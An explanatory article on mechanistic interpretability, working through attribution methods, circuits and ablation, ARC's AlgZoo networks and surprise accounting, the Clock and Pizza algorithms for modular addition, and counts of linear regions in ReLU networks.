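# Explaining what neural networks compute: which methods extend from small networks to convolutional, recurrent, transformer and actor-critic ones

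## What is a functional explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program made of simple arithmetic units joined by numerical weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them, often many thousands of times, until the network's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. A person can read every weight in the trained network and still not know what the network does with them. A functional explanation is an account of what function a network, or a part of it, computes, and how its parts produce that function.

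A very small case makes this concrete. Two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, go into a network, and one number, $y$, comes out. In between sit three units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,-x_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2-h_3$$

The difference $h_2-h_3$ equals $x_2$, whatever the sign of $x_2$. The unit $h_1$ equals the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, or zero if it doesn't. So the network outputs the larger of the two inputs by adding any excess of $x_1$ over $x_2$ to $x_2$. This is a complete functional explanation because it covers every pair of inputs and lets a person predict the output without running the network.

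When the inputs are 5 and 3, the network outputs 5, and one might say the first input mattered most. This is an attribution, a score for how much each input or internal part contributed to one particular output. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives $x_1$ a score of 5 and $x_2$ a score of 0. It would give the same scores for a network that ignored $x_2$ and copied $x_1$.

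Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, are 3.5 and 1.5 instead. But a network computing $0.7x_1+0.5x_2$ has the same Shapley values and the same output, 5, on this input. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 3.1 increases the weighted sum but leaves the larger of the two numbers unchanged. The paper that introduced integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gives a similar example for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. For inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the 1, while the Shapley method splits it evenly between the inputs. The paper acknowledges that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

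The ambiguity also arises outside toy examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline and which score inputs separately when the inputs do not interact. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley-based method. For any such method, uncountably many pairs of models have the same scores at an input but behave arbitrarily differently around it. The proof applies to model classes rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, which include ordinary neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. Attribution can therefore be quite informative to someone who already knows a good deal about the form of the function, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

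Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses an example from CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone when the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. A heatmap would correctly mark the label as the important region, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relies on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict the same mistake for other objects.

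Attribution can also score how strongly one internal part of a network influenced another, which produces a graph of influences. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call their explanations incomplete because nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. An arrow shows how much one part affected another, but not the function connecting them.

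A full functional explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, the larger of two numbers is also $(x_1+x_2+|x_1-x_2|)/2$, and a network built on that formula would agree with the network above on every input while taking different steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and use "explanatory faithfulness" only when an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations.

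### The phrase and where it comes from

"Functional explanation" is not a standard term for this. Work on explainable AI often uses "functional" for explanations by purpose. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) borrows a distinction from psychology between functional understanding, which concerns goals, and mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and processes. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) lists "functional" as a synonym for "teleological". Here the phrase has only the sense given at the start and implies nothing about purpose. Most of the relevant research is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its guiding question as "How did my model solve this general class of problems?", in contrast to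 the older question of why a model made one particular decision.

The underlying idea is older than modern AI. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that we explain a system's capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities of the parts and describing how the parts are organised. In his plainest example, an assembly line can produce its product because each station can do its own task and the tasks happen in a certain order. Similarly, the heart's pumping explains circulation, a capacity of the larger system. Philosophers in the 1950s and 60s, including Ernest Nagel, had mostly taken a statement such as "the function of the heart is to pump blood" to explain why animals have hearts, a view Cummins rejected.

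A standing objection is that this account assigns functions too freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe that happens to act as a one-way valve, and so would seem to have a function. Cummins replies that functions are relative to the capacity being studied, and that an analysis is more valuable when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind. The little network meets this standard to a modest degree, because subtracting and cutting off at zero are simpler operations than picking the larger of two numbers, and neither is a comparison.

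An explanation of a neural network likewise always concerns some behaviour on some range of inputs, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. If the network above only receives positive numbers, $h_3$ is always zero, so an explanation can leave it out. That explanation would be incomplete if the network also received negative numbers.

Many published explanations describe only what makes a single unit respond. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines the goal of such a description as a human-readable approximation of the function from the network's input to that unit's activation. An example is "$h_1$ is large when $x_1$ is well above $x_2$". This description omits how the network uses $h_1$, which is also part of the unit's role.

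### From a plain network to an actor-critic agent

Units such as $h_1$ are neurons, and the number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation. Neurons come in layers, and a layer's activations together form a vector. In a plain multilayer network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The commonest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With the weights in a matrix $W$ and the biases in a vector $b$, a layer turns its input $x$ into

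$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, however tall the stack.

A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, looks at a small window of the image at a time and applies the same weights at every position:

$$h_k(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{u,v,c}W_k(u,v,c)\;x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $k$ indexes the filter (one set of shared weights), $(i,j)$ is a position in the image, $(u,v)$ runs over the window, and $c$ runs over the input channels, such as red, green and blue. A 3-by-3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights and one bias, whatever the size of the image. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the usual progression, in which early layers detect edges and curves, pooling layers merge neighbouring outputs, and later layers respond to more complex shapes.

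A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. The new state depends on the old state and the current item:

$$h_t=\sigma(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step, and $\sigma$ is again a simple nonlinear function. When the network reaches the end of a sentence, any information it retains about the beginning has to be in $h_t$.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work on all the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text side by side. Each position has a vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of overwriting it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, one block is

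$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP part is a plain network applied to each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Several attention heads run in parallel. For every pair of positions, each head computes how well a "query" vector at one matches a "key" vector at the other. It turns the matches into percentages and uses them as weights to average information from across the text. These weights change with the input, unlike those in a plain layer. Because the attention and MLP parts add their outputs to the vector at each position, the final vector is the original input vector plus all their contributions, which a researcher can examine one by one.

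An actor-critic agent differs in another way. It can be made of any of the layers above. What sets it apart is that it has two outputs and learns by acting in an environment. The actor output gives a probability for each available action in the current situation $s_t$, and the critic output, $V(s_t)$, predicts the total future reward. After each action the agent receives a reward $r_t$, and training compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

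$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and training makes the action more likely and raises the critic's estimate. An explanation of such an agent must account for two functions, the actor's and the critic's, which often share layers. The agent's actions also affect which inputs it sees next.

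### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or weakening the feature changes the network's behaviour accordingly. A single neuron sometimes corresponds to a single feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

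Superposition is a popular explanation of why neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. It is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, a two-neuron layer can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU in the next layer turns into zero. When two features are present at strength 1, the reading for each is only half its true strength, so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites toy networks that explicitly show superposition, so it does occur. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they point to work in which polysemantic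 neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a set of parts and connections inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be neurons, attention heads, whole layers or features. For positive inputs, the circuit that computes the larger of two numbers consists of $h_1$, $h_2$ and their connections.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. Setting $h_1$ to zero when the inputs are 5 and 3 lowers the output from 5 to 3. With inputs 3 and 5, it changes nothing because $h_1$ is already zero, so an ablation on one input can easily miss a part that matters on others. Researchers sometimes replace the part's activation with its average instead of zero, and the two methods can give different results.

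Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, and it can separate hypotheses that ablation cannot. For example, it can test whether $h_1$ carries the value of $x_1$. When the network runs on 9 and 8, $h_1$ equals 1. Putting that 1 into the run on 5 and 3 makes the output 4, which is not the larger number in either pair. This result is expected if $h_1$ carries a difference, and it rules out the hypothesis that $h_1$ carries $x_1$.

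### Three ways to outgrow a method

A network with three neurons is easy to explain. People can try to explain the whole behaviour of a small network from its weights, usually when it was trained on a single simple task. A method can fail on larger networks because they have more parameters, more depth or time steps, or a different kind of layer. These difficulties are separate, so a method may handle one but not another.

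The most direct way to explain a ReLU network is to list every combination of on and off neurons that can occur. Within each combination, the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so the list is a full description. The network that computes the larger of two numbers needs four entries, but a single layer of 100 neurons could need up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Time steps also lengthen the list, without adding any weights. In a ReLU recurrent network with ten neurons, a sequence of fifty items produces 500 on-or-off values. The method still works in principle for convolution, since a convolutional layer is a plain layer in which many weights are zero and the rest repeat. It fails for attention, even in a tiny transformer, because the averaging weights vary smoothly with the input and no on-or-off list can capture them.

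Current methods are similarly uneven. Bushnaq and colleagues note that methods that describe activations in terms of learned features have had trouble covering both attention and MLP layers. Their own method splits up the weights instead and can in principle be used on any architecture, but they applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, which they call "still a small model". Most techniques for finding circuits in language models explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviour spanning many generated tokens is still hard to explain.

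## What does a complete explanation of a small network look like?

The three-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers has hand-picked weights. Trained weights are less tidy, so a complete explanation takes more work. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 collection of test networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task with a known answer. Researchers at ARC, which works on the theory of AI alignment, think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. They have not managed to explain one with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

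The collection came out during an argument about what interpretability research should aim for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. ARC thinks ambitious interpretability research has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models". Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should expect to explain these networks first.

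### A recurrent network with ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of them takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It has two hidden neurons and no biases. Its state is $h_1$ after the first number and $h_2$ after the second, and it ends with one score for each position:

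$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi}x_0),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_1+W^{hi}x_1),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_2$$

The three matrices hold 2, 4 and 4 weights. The network's answer is the position with the higher score. It gets about 1 answer in 13,000 wrong on inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

It helps to start with a version that ARC's researchers built by hand, which is never wrong. Call its two neurons $u$ and $v$. Both start at zero, and each new number $x$ updates them together:

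$$u\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-u+v),\qquad v\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+u-v)$$

At the end, the score for the first position is $u-v$ and the score for the second is $v-u$.

After the first number, one neuron equals $\max(0,x_0)$ and the other equals $\max(0,-x_0)$, so together they store $x_0$ with its sign. At the next step, the recurrent weights turn this pair into $-x_0$ for the first neuron and $+x_0$ for the second. The second number adds $x_1$ to the first neuron's input and $-x_1$ to the second's, so the neurons become $\max(0,x_1-x_0)$ and $\max(0,x_0-x_1)$. The scores are then $x_1-x_0$ for the first position and $x_0-x_1$ for the second, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

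The trained network works in nearly the same way, but this only becomes visible after rescaling. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. One can therefore multiply all the weights into a neuron by $c$ and divide all the weights out of it by $c$ without changing any output. With a suitable $c$ for each neuron, the input weights become exactly $+1$ and $-1$. The other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built version, and the recurrent matrix has the form

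$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0<p,s\le 1\le q,r$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Let $\Delta$ be the second score minus the first, so that $\Delta$ should be positive when $x_0>x_1$ and negative when $x_1>x_0$. When $x_0$ is positive, following the equations through gives

$$\Delta=B\max(0,\,rx_0-x_1)-A\max(0,\,x_1-px_0)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive numbers that come from the output weights. If $x_1$ is above $rx_0$, only the $A$ term is active, so $\Delta$ is negative. This is right, because $r$ is at least 1 and $x_1$ must therefore be the larger number. If $x_1$ is below $px_0$, only the $B$ term is active and $\Delta$ is positive, which is also right. In between, both terms are active and

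$$\Delta=(Ap+Br)\,x_0-(A+B)\,x_1$$

Negative values of $x_0$ give three more pieces of the same kind, with $q$ and $s$ in place of $p$ and $r$. The plane of possible inputs splits into six wedges that meet at the origin. The network is always right in four of them. The line $x_0=x_1$, where the correct answer changes, runs through the other two. The network is right for every input in those two wedges only if the two coefficients in the last formula are equal. ARC found that training had made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

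The error rate follows from this figure. In those two wedges, the network switches its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians, so the wrong answers in the two wedges together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate is about 1 in $2\pi\times2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

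### Deducing behaviour instead of sampling it

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. "Mechanistic" means that the network's average behaviour is deduced from its weights, without running it on samples. The calculation above is an example.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to a network's internal parts, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sample inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't assume that they do so in general. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested,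 out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because the analysis has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100.

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If a network chooses among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights, and ARC would count that as mechanistic but very crude. ARC therefore judges estimates by two standards, surprise accounting and a comparison with random sampling.

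### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting measures how improbable a network's behaviour still is once the explanation is known. The total, in bits, has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that was equally likely to be true or false adds one bit to an explanation's total, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in $2^{11}$ adds 11 bits. Steps that would work for any weights add no bits.

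The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit but reduces the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$, for a total of about 107 bits. The best explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is an exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Establishing this takes 23 one-bit checks and leaves no remaining surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

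For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1. It adds 4 bits for comparing the two coefficients in each of the four safe wedges and 11 bits for each of the two near-equalities, for a total of about 40. The 4 bits for the wedges are arguably unnecessary, since the sizes of the recurrent weights already settle those comparisons. The remaining surprise is close to zero because the calculation is essentially exact.

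ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Roughly, training accounts for a certain amount of apparent coincidence in the weights, and an explanation that relies on no more coincidence than that leaves nothing unexplained. ARC says that the 40 bits of surprise "plausibly" match the optimisation, since training probably had to push the coefficients together. This is the weakest step in the case for full understanding, because ARC estimates the surprise quite carefully but only guesses at the amount of optimisation. The optimisation can at least be no greater than the number of bits needed to store the weights.

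Explanations of this sort don't have to be proofs. A proof about a network must cover every way its parts could interact, including interactions that don't affect the behaviour, so its guarantees get looser as the network grows. ARC instead assumes there is no further structure until someone points some out, much as people estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros although nobody has proved it. A newly discovered pattern can therefore overturn the conclusion.

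### Competing with random sampling

The other standard is more practical. The obvious way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on $N$ random inputs and count the correct answers. The expected squared error of that estimate is the variance of a single result divided by $N$. A mechanistic method matches sampling if, with as much computing time as those $N$ runs take, it achieves

$$\text{mean squared error}\le\frac{\text{variance of one result}}{N}$$

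ARC conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that meets this standard at any budget, if the estimator is given a short explanation of the particular network. ARC calls this the "matching sampling principle". Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC also requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

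Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare probability. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Anyone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$, which takes about three million samples in all instead of about $10^{18}$. For the ten-parameter network, a few arithmetic operations give an estimate that would otherwise take tens of thousands of runs.

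A method could meet this standard without giving anyone a functional explanation in the sense used here. ARC expects the explanations its estimators use to be in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every linear piece is feasible for the ten-parameter network, but on a long sequence the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain and take far longer than sampling.

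The next network up, with four neurons and three input numbers, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. A full list of its pieces is already too long to be a satisfactory explanation. ARC's researchers shortened it by using approximate symmetries among the weights, and produced two accuracy estimates that are roughly as efficient as sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand the network in the sense of surprise accounting, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

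With 16 neurons and ten input numbers, the network has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Each run involves 160 on-or-off values, so a list of pieces is hopeless. The researchers looked for recognisable features in the hidden state instead, and found that neurons 2 and 4 are nearly cut off from the rest. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

$$n_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4),\qquad n_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)$$

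where $x$ is the newest number. Given the sequence 3, 1, 5, the pair $(n_2,n_4)$ goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). The sum of the two is always the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat it. This is the same arithmetic as in the hand-made network for the larger of two numbers, spread over time.

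Other neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x)$, the amount by which the newest number falls short of the running maximum. Neuron 6 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x)$, which makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the newest. Neuron 1 combines neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 and leaves out the number two places before the newest. These maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to design a 22-neuron network with 99% accuracy.

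But they had explained only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to anything in their own design. The formulas are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. Above all, nobody can derive the 95.3% figure from these formulas.

Sampling is also very hard to beat on a network this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, and a thousand runs usually give the accuracy to within about one percentage point. ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation, and would consider success a major research breakthrough. Since a method could be close by luck on one network, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy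 versions.

Keane, one of the readers who took up the challenge, confirmed that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, and found that the order in which the two largest numbers arrive determines which of the comparing neurons ReLU sets to zero. If the largest comes first, each gap between the two has its own pattern of zeros. Once the pattern is known, every step is linear, so one can study a whole run with matrix algebra. Keane also found that the network makes no mistakes if every input except the two largest is set to zero. The smaller numbers must therefore be involved in its errors, so an analysis that omits them cannot predict the error rate.

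In the abstract of *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on August 31, 2026, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and the sampling target as surprisingly hard to reach. ARC has had more success with wide, non-recurrent networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beats sampling on these networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened a prize contest in June on the same random networks, not AlgZoo. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even with random weights, because using the same weights at every step allows more intricate structure to arise.

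### Addition on a circle

The number of parameters is not the main obstacle to explaining a network. The best-known explanation of a small network is of a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the recurrent network that ARC failed to explain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

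The network's method also resembles a clock. It represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. The frequency $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so that going up by 113 leads back to the same point. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, which it can do by multiplying and adding coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
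$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer. But on a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.99, which brings its total well below the right answer's.

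Several independent findings support this account. The matrix that turns input numbers into vectors contains only six of the 56 possible frequencies with any strength, and later layers use only five of these significantly. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the formulas for $a+b$ explain over 90% of the variance in the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

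Ablations gave the most direct evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's loss (the error measure used in training) rose considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation omits were slightly harmful. Erasing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network worse than uniform guessing.

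The explanation also accounted for a delayed improvement during training, which researchers call grokking. The network was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers and soon memorised them, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100%. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

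### A different algorithm for the same sums

It would be natural to conclude that this is how transformers do modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change to the network can lead to another method. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. The standard network used the method above, which they call the Clock. The network with constant attention also placed numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points:

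$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the disc contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza. It needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The Clock has to multiply the two inputs together, which attention makes possible.

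The two methods give slightly different scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula makes the network less confident when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network with constant attention showed this weakness when the researchers left it with a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

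Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, varying the strength of attention between constant and normal. Among networks with circular representations, those with weak attention generally learned the Pizza and those with strong attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may mix the two methods.

Many of the networks didn't cleanly follow either algorithm. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% had representations that met the researchers' strict test for circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another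 that gives exactly the same answers. The percentages include networks with weakened attention, so they don't measure how common the Clock is among ordinary transformers.

### Why these tasks are kind to the analyst

A network that does modular addition is unusually easy to explain, even with 200,000 parameters, because mathematicians already had a convenient way to describe the task. Any function that repeats every 113 steps is a sum of waves with known frequencies, so the researchers could convert each weight matrix into frequencies and see that only a few mattered. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, point out that this tool is "specific to the modular addition task". No equally convenient tool exists for finding the second-largest of ten numbers, let alone for continuing a paragraph of English.

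There are also only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues could test the network on every one. The AlgZoo networks take real numbers, which can't all be tested. Weight decay also helped Nanda and colleagues by removing most of what their network had memorised, which left a single method to explain. They expect larger models to use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and report that even this analysis took a lot of manual work.

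The addition network also makes almost no mistakes. An approximate account of its scores is enough to predict its answers, because the right answer scores far higher than the others. The 432-parameter network is wrong on nearly one input in twenty, often enough that an explanation has to cover the errors too. Those errors depend on small differences in score that an approximate account leaves out.

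## Can a network's function be read from its weights as it grows?

The six wedges that explain the ten-parameter network are called linear regions. Each is a flat-sided set of inputs for which the same neurons are on, so one formula applies to the whole set. Whether anyone can list all of a larger network's formulas depends on how many regions it has.

### Counting the pieces

Each neuron in the first layer divides the space of inputs along one flat boundary. A layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs can produce at most

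$$\binom{n}{0}+\binom{n}{1}+\dots+\binom{n}{d}$$

regions. With 100 neurons and two inputs this is 5,051, the largest number of parts into which 100 straight lines can cut a plane. Such a layer can reach $2^{100}$ regions only if it has at least 100 inputs.

Depth can make the number grow much faster. Take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and a layer of two neurons that computes

$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

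The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half. A second copy of the layer folds it again, which gives four straight pieces, and ten copies give 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons. A single layer of 20 neurons can make at most 21. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues extended the folding argument to many inputs in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). By their formula, a network with two inputs and ten layers of ten neurons can have at least $2\times10^{14}$ linear regions, while one layer of 100 neurons with the same inputs can have at most 5,051.

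These networks have weights chosen to produce as many regions as possible. Trained networks seem to have far fewer. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that a randomly initialised network has, on average, at most about as many patterns as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever its depth. In their experiments the count stayed near this level during training, even when the networks were memorising random data, which should increase it. With two inputs and 100 neurons, this means thousands of regions rather than hundreds of trillions.

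But this only helps when there are very few inputs. A small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and the number of neurons, perhaps a few thousand, raised to the 784th power is too large to be useful. The result is also an average, so a particular trained network could still have many regions.

For convolutional networks, the main difficulty is therefore the number of pixels. The folding example is a recurrent network run for ten steps, so a few recurrent weights can produce an enormous list. To make such a list for a network with attention, one would have to hold the attention percentages fixed. The rest of the network is then piecewise linear, apart from any rescaling steps, but the list describes only the inputs that produce those percentages.

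### Following a distribution through the layers

Many questions about a network concern its average behaviour and can sometimes be answered without examining every region. ARC's main method for this is cumulant propagation, which describes a layer's activations statistically and calculates how each operation in the network changes that description.

The description consists of the activations' cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. Third-order cumulants, for example, capture skewness and some relations among three neurons that don't show up in any pair.

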